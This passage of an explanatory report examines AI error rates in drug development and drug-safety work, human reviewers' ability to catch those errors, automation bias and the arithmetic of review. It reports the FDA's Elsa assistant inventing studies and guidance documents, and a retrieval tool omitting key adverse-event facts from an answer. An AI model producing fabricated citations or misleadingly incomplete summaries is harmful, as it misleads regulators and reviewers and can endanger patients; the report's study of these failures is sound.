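The drafts also differ from Weave's later description of them. When it announced in September 2026 that Takeda would use its platform in 14 active drug programs, Weave Bio (2026) gave the study's result as "approximately 95%" faithfulness to the source data. The nearest figure in the paper is the correctness score, and neither figure measures what a draft leaves out.

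According to the same announcement, Takeda also uses the software to help answer questions from regulators. It has handled more than 100 questions with no extraction errors identified, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% per question. The AI's answers had an average quality score of 68%, against a goal of 50% to 70%, so they too are drafts for a person to improve.

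Eser and colleagues tested only summaries of laboratory and animal studies, and they caution that their results may not hold for clinical protocols or manufacturing documents. The same caution applies to clinical study reports, which are often written from statistical tables and where the hard part is deciding what the trial's results mean.

### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

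A reviewer can check a false statement by comparing it with the linked source. Because an omission has no sentence or link to check, the reviewer can find it only by reading the source or knowing what the document should contain.

The source may be too long to read in full. Even the manual estimate for the first Takeda application, 100 hours for 18,870 pages, works out to about 189 pages an hour, so the writers cannot have expected to read everything closely, but they know where to look. A toxicologist expects a dose-formulation analysis and will search for it if it is missing from the draft, while a less experienced writer might think the same draft is complete.

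A second language model may not catch what the first one omits. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tests models on CONSORT, a checklist of what reports of randomized trials should contain. The models were efficient at recognizing information that was present but had a "profound inability" to detect what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes "omission blindness".

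Ordinary software can do better if the required content is known. Eser and colleagues suggest templates with mandatory fields, which would reject a draft without a dose-formulation analysis. Such templates catch only the omissions someone anticipated, and an unexpected finding, such as tremors in two dogs, would not have its own field.

The severity of an error depends on the decision that someone will make with the document. For example, someone may use the summary of an animal study to decide how much of the drug to give the first volunteer. An omission can be less serious than a false statement. Leaving out a buffer recipe does no harm, but changing "decreased" to "increased" can reverse a conclusion.

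### Extracting, coding and judging safety reports

Companies use AI for similar work when they process reports of side effects, but each report involves several tasks, and a tool can be good at one and poor at another.

The best result for extraction is from the drug-company trial in the CIOMS report, where people corrected about 3.5% of the facts GPT-4 extracted. Nobody measured the human error rate on the same cases. The result for summaries was far worse in the GSK guardrail study by Hakim and colleagues, where only 35% of case histories were rated clinically accurate, but that study used a small model that is now old.

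Coding means replacing a reporter's words with standard terms from the MedDRA dictionary, so "my heart was racing" might become "palpitations". Safety teams count these terms to look for patterns. A single miscoded report has little effect, but software that repeatedly miscodes the same complaint can hide a safety problem. If it codes some reports of a racing heart as palpitations and others as anxiety, each count may look too small to investigate.

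Judging causality is different because there may be no right answer on record. A specialist considers when the symptoms began, whether they stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, what else the patient took and what doctors already know about the drug. Two competent specialists can weigh the same facts differently, so an AI's error rate on causality measures how often it disagrees with a chosen expert or panel.

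A model can also repeat someone else's judgment but omit the facts a reader would need to question it. In one answer about severe adverse events, DiscoVerse reported that the investigators considered none of them related to the drug. It did not mention that patients at that dose had developed wasting and fluid around the heart.

For sorting reports by seriousness, accuracy can be a misleading measure. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports, of which 500 are serious, and its software recognizes 95% of the serious reports and 90% of the others:

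| | Software says serious | Software says not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 475 | 25 |
| Other reports | 950 | 8,550 |

The software is right about 90% of the time, but a program that labeled every report "not serious" would be right 95% of the time while missing all 500 serious cases.

Dismissing the 950 false alarms would take about 79 hours if a specialist spent five minutes on each. The 25 missed cases may do much more harm, because nobody has a reason to look at them again soon. Companies generally have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction to regulators, and that deadline can pass while the report waits in the routine queue. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000, a safety team may have only a handful of reports to learn from. Missing one or two could delay a warning while more patients take the drug.

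False alarms can also do harm, because a team that has to dismiss two for every real case, as in this example, may start to dismiss them too quickly. But a company can usually handle the extra work by adding staff or improving the software, while it cannot assess a report that it does not know is serious.

### Elsa, the FDA's own assistant

The FDA has had trouble with the same kinds of error in its own work. In June 2025, it gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. According to Athni's *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Elsa's intended uses included summarizing adverse events, comparing drug labels and reviewing trial protocols.

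The following month, CNN reported that three employees said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One said that anything they lacked time to double-check was unreliable. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer said they had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cited FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents. One invented document was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

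Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, accepted that Elsa was no different from other language models, which "could potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, told NOTUS that such models "inherently hallucinate" and that the agency had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

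These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, and nobody has published how many of Elsa's answers they checked. The accounts show that Elsa produced false citations, but not how often or whether any affected a decision about a drug. In the guidance example, staff found the error because they searched for the document. A misrepresented result from a real study would be harder to catch, because a search would find the study and only someone who read it would notice the problem.

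Checking also takes time. Futurism quotes another employee who complained of wasting "a lot of extra time" because they had to be vigilant when using Elsa.

Elsa has changed since then. The original version had no internet connection, and the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS said it could not open agency files. When staff asked it for a reference without supplying documents, it had to rely on what the model had learned in training. The agency later replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. In May 2026, FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can search the web through a secure service. The agency also began connecting Elsa to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of its data sources and systems.

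These changes should make invented references less common and easier to check. Elsa could still retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one, as DiscoVerse did with access to Roche's own archive. Athni warns that an error could now spread through a review because staff will use the connected system for more of their work.

The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation". Its announcement does not give an error rate for Elsa or explain how staff do these checks. The checks also require enough staff, and Athni notes that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them. Makary and Walsh have since left the agency, but its use of AI may keep growing. According to Bilodeau, the FDA announced plans in December 2025 to use more AI agents in reviews of new products, inspections and administrative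 work.

### Why these rates cannot be averaged

Set side by side, the results have many gaps. A dash means that the study's main results do not include the rate.

| Task and source | What counts as an error | AI alone | People alone | AI with human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, otto-SR | An eligible study missed | 3.3% | 18.3% | – |
| Extraction, otto-SR | A wrong data point | 6.9% | 20.3% | – |
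| Extraction, Gartlehner and colleagues | A wrong or missing item | – | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Archive questions, Zheng and colleagues | A wrong response | 5.7–14.8% | – | – |
| IND summaries, Eser and colleagues | No error rate, only quality scores | – | – | – |
| Safety reports, trial in the CIOMS report | A fact that people corrected | 3.5% | – | – |
| Japanese safety reports, Hakim and colleagues | A case history that was not clinically accurate | 65% | – | – |

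Averaging the "AI alone" column would mix error rates for single facts with error rates for whole documents. The 3.5% for safety reports is the error rate per fact, and each case had about 69 facts. If the errors fell at random, about 91% of cases would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the true share is likely lower, but most cases could still need correction. The 65% in the last row counts whole cases, so the two tools may be much closer in quality than the percentages suggest.

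The studies also treat severity differently. Gartlehner and colleagues reported major errors separately. In the DiscoVerse study, an answer that gave the top weekly dose as 45 mg/kg instead of 60 counted as one false positive, and so did the answer about volunteers who had never taken the drug. A project leader would probably worry far more about the second answer.

A more basic difficulty is that people produced the reference answers, and their mistakes can make an AI look either worse or better than it is. Suppose an AI is wrong on 3% of items and the reference is wrong on another 5%. A researcher who trusts the reference will count both as AI errors and report an error rate of 8%. If the AI instead makes the same mistakes as the reference, the researcher will count those mistakes as correct answers.

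The otto-SR screening test used the original reviewers' decisions as its reference, so if otto-SR found an eligible study they had overlooked, the test would have counted it as a false alarm. Reviewers do seem to overlook eligible studies. Later in the study, the team used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for careful systematic reviews. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, though some of the additional studies may have been too new for the original reviewers to find. After people had verified the data, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

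Researchers often try to improve a reference standard by having experts settle disagreements between methods. This exposes errors that only one method made, but if both methods miss the same number, they agree and no expert checks it. The preprint of the Gartlehner study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls its reference standard "enhanced human data extraction", and any mistakes left after the enhancement became part of that standard.

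Sometimes more than one answer is acceptable. The two methods in that study gave different answers for 22.8% of the items, but their error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% add up to only 20%. If these percentages all cover the same items, the judges must have accepted two different answers for at least 2.8% of them, which is more than the 2-point difference in accuracy between the methods.

An expert's verdict can be doubtful even when the expert has the source open. The "hallucinated adverse event" in the DiscoVerse study was capillary leak syndrome, a dangerous loss of fluid from small blood vessels, in patients who received 0.25 mg/kg of a drug by infusion. The experts marked it as invented because it was not in the report. Another DiscoVerse answer describes the same syndrome at the same dose, also given into a vein, with details of its severity. The experts' only objection to that answer was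 that it left out other adverse events. The drug names are hidden, so the two answers may be about different drugs. If the drug is the same, either DiscoVerse invented the syndrome twice and the experts missed it once, or the syndrome was real and appeared in a document that one of the experts had not opened.

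## How well people catch the errors of AI

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. To measure it, researchers have to know where the errors are, so they usually plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers miss. A log of approvals does not show how many errors a reviewer missed, because an approved draft looks the same whether it was correct or the reviewer overlooked something.

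Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how well medicinal chemists or drug-safety reviewers catch AI errors. The same may be true of medical writers and toxicologists, though that is less certain. Studies of language models in drug safety mostly measure other things. Several of those in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* compare a chatbot with specialists. In one, ChatGPT handled drug counseling questions well but was much weaker than pharmacists at recognizing complex adverse reactions. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* compares the time that Bayer's French drug-safety team spent on 122 cases with and without the tool. Neither result shows whether a specialist would notice a wrong drug name in a draft. The evidence on catching errors comes mainly from studies of physicians, radiologists and pharmacists.

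### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

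Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs more accurately than the AI did (81% against 73%), and the two together reached 90%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, while the AI alone scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If they are right, an experienced synthetic chemist should be able to improve a language model's synthesis plan a lot. But a graduate researcher checking data extracted by otto-SR, which was better at extraction than such researchers, might sometimes replace a correct entry with a wrong one.

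About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Open-ended tasks, which are closer to drafting a document, showed a gain of 0.19 from combining people and AI, but there were too few of these results to rule out no gain. Most of the experiments also predate the spread of chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomized trial, found a similar pattern with a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, and the model alone outscored physicians with or without access to it.

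These averages combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. A company that relies on human review needs to know what people do when the AI is wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Qazi's group ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

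Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. If these averages cover all six cases, and the flawed set did no harm in the three cases where the researchers left the advice unchanged, the share of right diagnoses fell by about 29 percentage points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

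The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the second group's lack of good advice rather than harm from the bad advice. Other research suggests that bad advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what people achieved without AI recommendations.

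The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, with a suggested rating shown for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

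| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had the image in front of them, got more than half of these scans wrong. Simulated AI is common in this field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, counts seven studies, a third of its sample, that did not use a working system. People may rely more or less on a product they use every day than on one they meet in an experiment, and it is hard to guess which.

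### Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to drug-safety work. Thirty US pharmacists compared a photograph of pills in a vial with a reference image and accepted or rejected the vial. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. For half of the pharmacists, the software also displayed the model's confidence. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

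| Contents of the vial and AI advice | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists made the right decision on 91.3% of all vials alone, 94.2% with the AI's plain advice and 93.1% with the confidence display. Both versions therefore improved overall accuracy, although the plain advice made pharmacists less accurate on the vials the AI got wrong.

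Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence display protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept a wrong drug, but the second row is weak evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two such vials, so each group made 30 decisions, and the percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions against 23. The result for right drugs that the AI advised rejecting is firmer because each pharmacist saw 16 such vials. On those vials, pharmacists with either kind of advice did worse than pharmacists with none.

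### Why errors get past people

Catch rates in daily work could well be lower than the published ones, because experiments include more errors than a good tool would make, which keeps people more alert. The pharmacists' AI was 98.46% accurate, or wrong about once in 65 vials, but Lester and colleagues selected images that lowered its accuracy to 79%. Otherwise, the test would have needed far more vials to include enough mistakes. Pharmacists who have just seen 64 correct answers may look less hard at the next one. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi's group altered half of theirs.

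Practitioners have the same worry. In O'Connell's interview *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, published on November 30, 2026, two consultants at Eliquent Life Sciences discuss AI in drug manufacturing. "Complacency is a predictable response to a tool that usually gets things right," says Andy Greenberg, the firm's chief AI officer. This is the professional opinion of people who sell advice on the subject, and the interview contains no measurements.

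A finished draft can anchor the person checking it, meaning that they start from the draft's answer and adjust it too little. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes for patients leaving an emergency department. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. Six drafts had omitted something, but when the physicians wrote notes on the same six cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes.

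One invented treatment is limited evidence, and people do not always rely heavily on a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its wording in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. But a medical writer with a 200-page draft and a filing date has much less freedom to start again than a clinician, who can write a short message to a patient in a minute or two.

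According to MedPath's listing of the registration for Qazi's trial, time constraints, fatigue and incentives that favor speed can worsen automation bias. The trial did not vary any of these. Participants had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still missed errors, so more time is not enough by itself. Drug-safety staff may have much less. The case-processing trial in the CIOMS report left roughly 27 seconds per extracted fact, and the pharmacists checked 200 vials in a median of 59 minutes, or less than 18 seconds each. None of these studies compared the same reviewers at different speeds, and a company would need that comparison to set a workload.

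Experience helped people catch AI errors in the mammogram experiment and in most others. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the groups no longer differed significantly. A fluent argument may be persuasive enough to cancel a modest advantage in knowledge, but the result could also be noise.

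*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. This is a concern for molecule design, where the only independent check may be a calculation or an experiment.

### Skills that fade with use

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task, or at least recognize bad work. Routine use of AI could weaken that ability.

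The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that four centers in Poland began routine use of AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after that date. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found adenomas, which are precancerous growths, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

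The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors might have influenced the findings. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also lower detection. Losing a fifth of detections within months would be remarkably fast for a skill built over years, so a change in habits, such as waiting for the software to flag something, seems at least as likely as a loss of ability.

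Either explanation would be a problem for a drug company. A chemist who spends two years approving AI-written syntheses gets little practice in planning them, but rejecting a bad plan requires much the same knowledge. CIOMS has the same concern about safety specialists who no longer process ordinary cases. None of these studies measured the effect in chemists or safety specialists.

### The trial in which AI helped

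The strongest contrary evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial far larger than any of the experiments above. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, they randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and it helped the radiologists detect cancers.

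Screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). In women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93 (HealthDay, 2026). That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers claim only that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, though it also gave radiologists less reading to do.

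This result is compatible with what Dratsch and colleagues found with the same kind of image, though the two seem opposed. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, while the Swedish trial included all cases. If the AI is right often enough, the gains on those scans outweigh the harm on the rest. The pharmacists' results show both effects in a single experiment.

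Several features of the Swedish task probably made success easier than it would be for a reviewer of AI-written documents. The most important may be that the AI was checking something that already existed. A tumor is there whether or not the software sees it, and if the software misses it, a radiologist can still find it. A language model that drafts a case history can create the error. The pharmacists' figures give an idea of how forgiving the checking role is. On vials with the wrong drug, plain AI advice raised the catch rate from 81.2% to 91.8% when it was right and lowered it to 76.7% when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would be useful even if it let through two in three of the wrong vials. (This assumes that people would go on trusting such a poor tool, which they presumably wouldn't.)

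The trial also divided the work sensibly. Every scan still had at least one human reader, and the AI selected the scans where a second reader would help most. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed an average gain that was not statistically significant.

The radiologists were specialists doing one narrow task, with all the evidence on the screen. Someone reviewing a toxicology summary has to find the evidence, perhaps in a report of several hundred pages. Screening programs also find out about some of their misses when the cancers show up later, but a wrong dose in an old study summary may never be discovered. The trial changed too many things at once to show which of these features mattered most, but a company could copy some of them, for example by having people write the case histories and using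 the AI to look for mistakes.

### Warnings, training and confidence signals

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of biased AI advice. Of those who were warned, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing a single error was enough to count, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. People who followed the bad advice more also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so user satisfaction surveys are poor evidence that review is working.

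*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice from an AI system even after being told that it was unreliable. Flawed advice also misled the physicians in Qazi's trial, although they had 20 hours of training, ten times what Bayer's team needed to start using MyGenAssist.

A warning about the specific case may help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language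 models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the best evidence for any of the remedies here, since it was randomized and used a recent model. It may still overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and three other models have a good chance of spotting a mistake that no model made. Errors that models make themselves can be harder to catch. In the SureRoute test, most of the models ranked the same faulty plan first, so a light based on their agreement would have been green.

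Other confidence signals have a mixed record. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. In the GSK study by Hakim and colleagues, the model was on average more certain about the case histories it got wrong. A company should test whether its own signal is higher on wrong outputs before letting reviewers use it to decide what to skip.

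### Judging first, and checking claims one by one

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it, but it is unclear whether this improves the final decision. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, summarize two earlier experiments with opposite results. In one, physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when the advice came after their own first judgment. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, because those who had already made a judgment rarely changed it.

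Kim and colleagues' experiment measured trust in the AI rather than accuracy. Fifty pharmacists checked vials, and in one condition the AI's advice appeared only if it contradicted the decision they had just made. When the advice contradicted a correct decision, trust fell further than when the same kind of mistake appeared with the images from the start. A pharmacist who has lost trust may dismiss the AI's advice even when it is right.

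Recording one's own judgment before seeing the AI's suits some drug-development tasks much better than others. A safety specialist could record whether a case is serious, or whether the drug probably caused the reaction, before opening the AI's assessment. But a reviewer who first wrote their own version of a long summary would have no reason to use the AI.

For documents, an alternative is to check each claim against its source. None of the trials above tested this directly. The indirect case for it is good, because people defer more when checking is hard, and a link to the right passage makes checking easier. Gurram's annotators, who judged agents' answers without the correct data, missed errors that comparison with that data exposed. The link must be accurate, however. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who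 work at the FDA, tested Llama-4 on marking safety-related terms in side-effect reports. The model sometimes invented the positions where a term started and ended. Ordinary software that searches for the quoted words would be a safer way to place the highlight. Checking claims also doesn't reveal what a document leaves out.

### Testing and watching the reviewers

Of the remedies discussed here, only planting errors in the AI's output also measures how often reviewers miss errors. The company has to remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses before someone uses the output. CIOMS and Drapeau both suggest planting errors, but neither reports a trial of whether doing so helps reviewers catch more real ones.

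There is some reason to expect that planting errors in AI output would help reviewers catch real ones. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that researchers have neglected how people learn while working with AI, and stresses feedback. Drug-safety reviewers usually get very little feedback, because nobody tells them about the errors that they and everyone after them missed. With a planted error, they can learn the same day whether they caught it. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help keep reviewers alert.

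Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the ones the AI makes. If the AI usually swaps two drugs that both appear in the source, a misspelled drug name would test almost nothing. Planting only a few errors also gives an imprecise catch rate. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A planted error in a live safety database is dangerous if someone forgets to remove it, so it is better to use copies.

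Rotation means moving people between tasks before their attention drops. Lester and colleagues note that vigilance declines with fatigue and repetition, so it is sensible to follow an hour of checking with other work. None of the experiments here compared reviewers who did and did not rotate. Rotation might also protect skills if some of the other work were done without AI, which makes it more attractive than the direct evidence alone would justify. However, a safety specialist who rotates too widely may never learn how one particular tool fails.

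Site leaders can monitor checking without changing the work. In O'Connell's interview, Brice Dreamer, the other consultant, advises them to look into a correction rate that falls to zero or a sudden drop in review time. Either could mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking. Most review software already records both numbers, but a run without corrections can also happen by chance. A reviewer who normally corrects 3% of items would correct none of the next 50 about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰), even if neither the tool nor their attention had changed. For 200 items, the chance falls to about 0.2%, and a manager should find out what happened. Planting a few errors would usually show whether the reviewer is still checking, because an attentive reviewer will find most of them even if the AI has stopped making its own.

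## How much checking is enough

A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some in its AI's drafts. To work out how many finished items are wrong, it also needs to know how often the AI makes mistakes and how often reviewers change something that was right, for example by replacing the correct drug name, hydralazine, with hydroxyzine.

### What stays wrong after review

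The calculation needs three rates:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of items that are wrong before review.
- *d* is the reviewer's catch rate for those errors.
- *f* is the share of correct items that the reviewer spoils.

After review, the wrong items are the AI errors that the reviewer missed plus the correct items that the reviewer spoiled:

residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

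The table applies this to three invented cases of 10,000 items each.

| Rates | AI errors | Caught | Missed | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 5%, *d* = 70%, *f* = 0 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0 | 150 (1.5%) |
| *e* = 1%, *d* = 30%, *f* = 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 70 (0.7%) |
| *e* = 1%, *d* = 30%, *f* = 0.5% | 100 | 30 | 70 | about 50 | about 120 (1.2%) |

The first two rows could describe a company that replaces its tool with a better one. Reviewers now meet one error in 100 items instead of one in 20, and the example assumes that they pay less attention. The finished work still improves, and would even if they stopped reading, because only 100 items would be wrong. But 70% of the AI's errors now get through, compared with 30% before. At a minute per item, staff spend about 29 minutes for each error they catch with the old tool and more than five and a half hours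 with the new one.

In the third case, reviewers also introduce an error into one in every 200 correct items. They remove 30 errors but add about 50, so the company would have done better to skip the review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the residual error is smaller than *e*. Writing that out and canceling gives:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The left side is the share of items that reviewers repair, and the right side is the share they spoil. In the first case, reviewers could spoil up to 3.7% of the correct items before review did more harm than good. In the second, the limit is 0.3%. The limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

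Few studies report *f*, but the pharmacist experiment by Lester and colleagues allows a rough estimate. With plain advice, pharmacists overruled 81.2% of the AI's mistaken rejections and rejected 0.8% of the vials it had correctly accepted. Suppose that nearly every vial holds the right drug and that the AI is wrong 1.54% of the time, its normal rate. Review would then lower the error rate from 1.54% to about 1.1%, and pharmacists would have introduced nearly three quarters of the remaining errors. The estimate is rough because the AI made many more errors in the experiment than it normally would.

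A company can also use the formula to work out what share of errors its reviewers must catch. If it can tolerate one wrong drug name in 1,000 case histories and the AI gets 2% of them wrong, reviewers have to catch 95% of the errors without changing any correct names to wrong ones. Lester's pharmacists caught at best 86% of the AI's errors. Asking reviewers to read more carefully is unlikely to close that gap, so the company would need to lower the AI's error rate, *e*, first, for example with a hard check on drug names.

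### Weighing errors by harm

The formula gives all errors equal weight, even though a pharmacist who accepts the wrong drug may injure a patient, while rejecting a good vial only means a colleague has to check it again.

Let *a* be the average harm from the errors that reviewers catch, and *b* the average harm from the errors they introduce. Review then reduces harm if:

*a* × *ed* > *b* × (1 − *e*)*f*

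In the third case above, reviewers introduced 1.65 times as many errors as they removed. The review would still be worth doing if the errors they removed were, on average, more than 1.65 times as harmful as the ones they introduced.

Because *a* covers only the errors that reviewers catch, an overall catch rate can be misleading. Suppose that of 100 errors, 90 are typing slips worth one point of harm each and ten are wrong doses worth 50 points each. A reviewer who catches 30 slips removes 5% of the harm. Another who catches ten slips and five wrong doses has half the catch rate but removes 44% of the harm. Companies should therefore measure the catch rate for dangerous errors separately. Setting the weights takes judgment, much like rating decision consequence in FDA's model risk.

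### Sending only the doubtful items to a person

Checking everything takes time, so some companies may prefer a confidence threshold. The software gives each item a confidence score, and a person checks only the items that score below the threshold.

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 items are wrong. The software sends the 1,000 least certain items to a reviewer, and they contain 60 of the errors. Errors are fairly common in these items, so suppose the reviewer catches 70% of them. The reviewer then corrects 42 errors, and 58 remain. That is better than the second case above, with a tenth of the reading. But 40 of the remaining errors are in items that nobody read, so a better reviewer would not find them.

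Those 40 are the errors with high confidence scores, and the swapped drug name in the nurse's case could easily be one of them. A threshold is useful only if wrong items tend to score lower, and in the GSK study by Hakim and colleagues they didn't. Even accurate scores leave some errors undetected, since about 45 of 9,000 items correctly rated as 99.5% likely to be right will still be wrong.

A company can make thresholds safer in two ways. It can send some items to a person whatever their score, such as every report of a death. It can also have someone check a random sample of the items the software let through, since otherwise it won't know how many errors the software made with high confidence.

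### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is just under 5%, and it is even lower at higher error rates. Statisticians therefore call 1% the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate.

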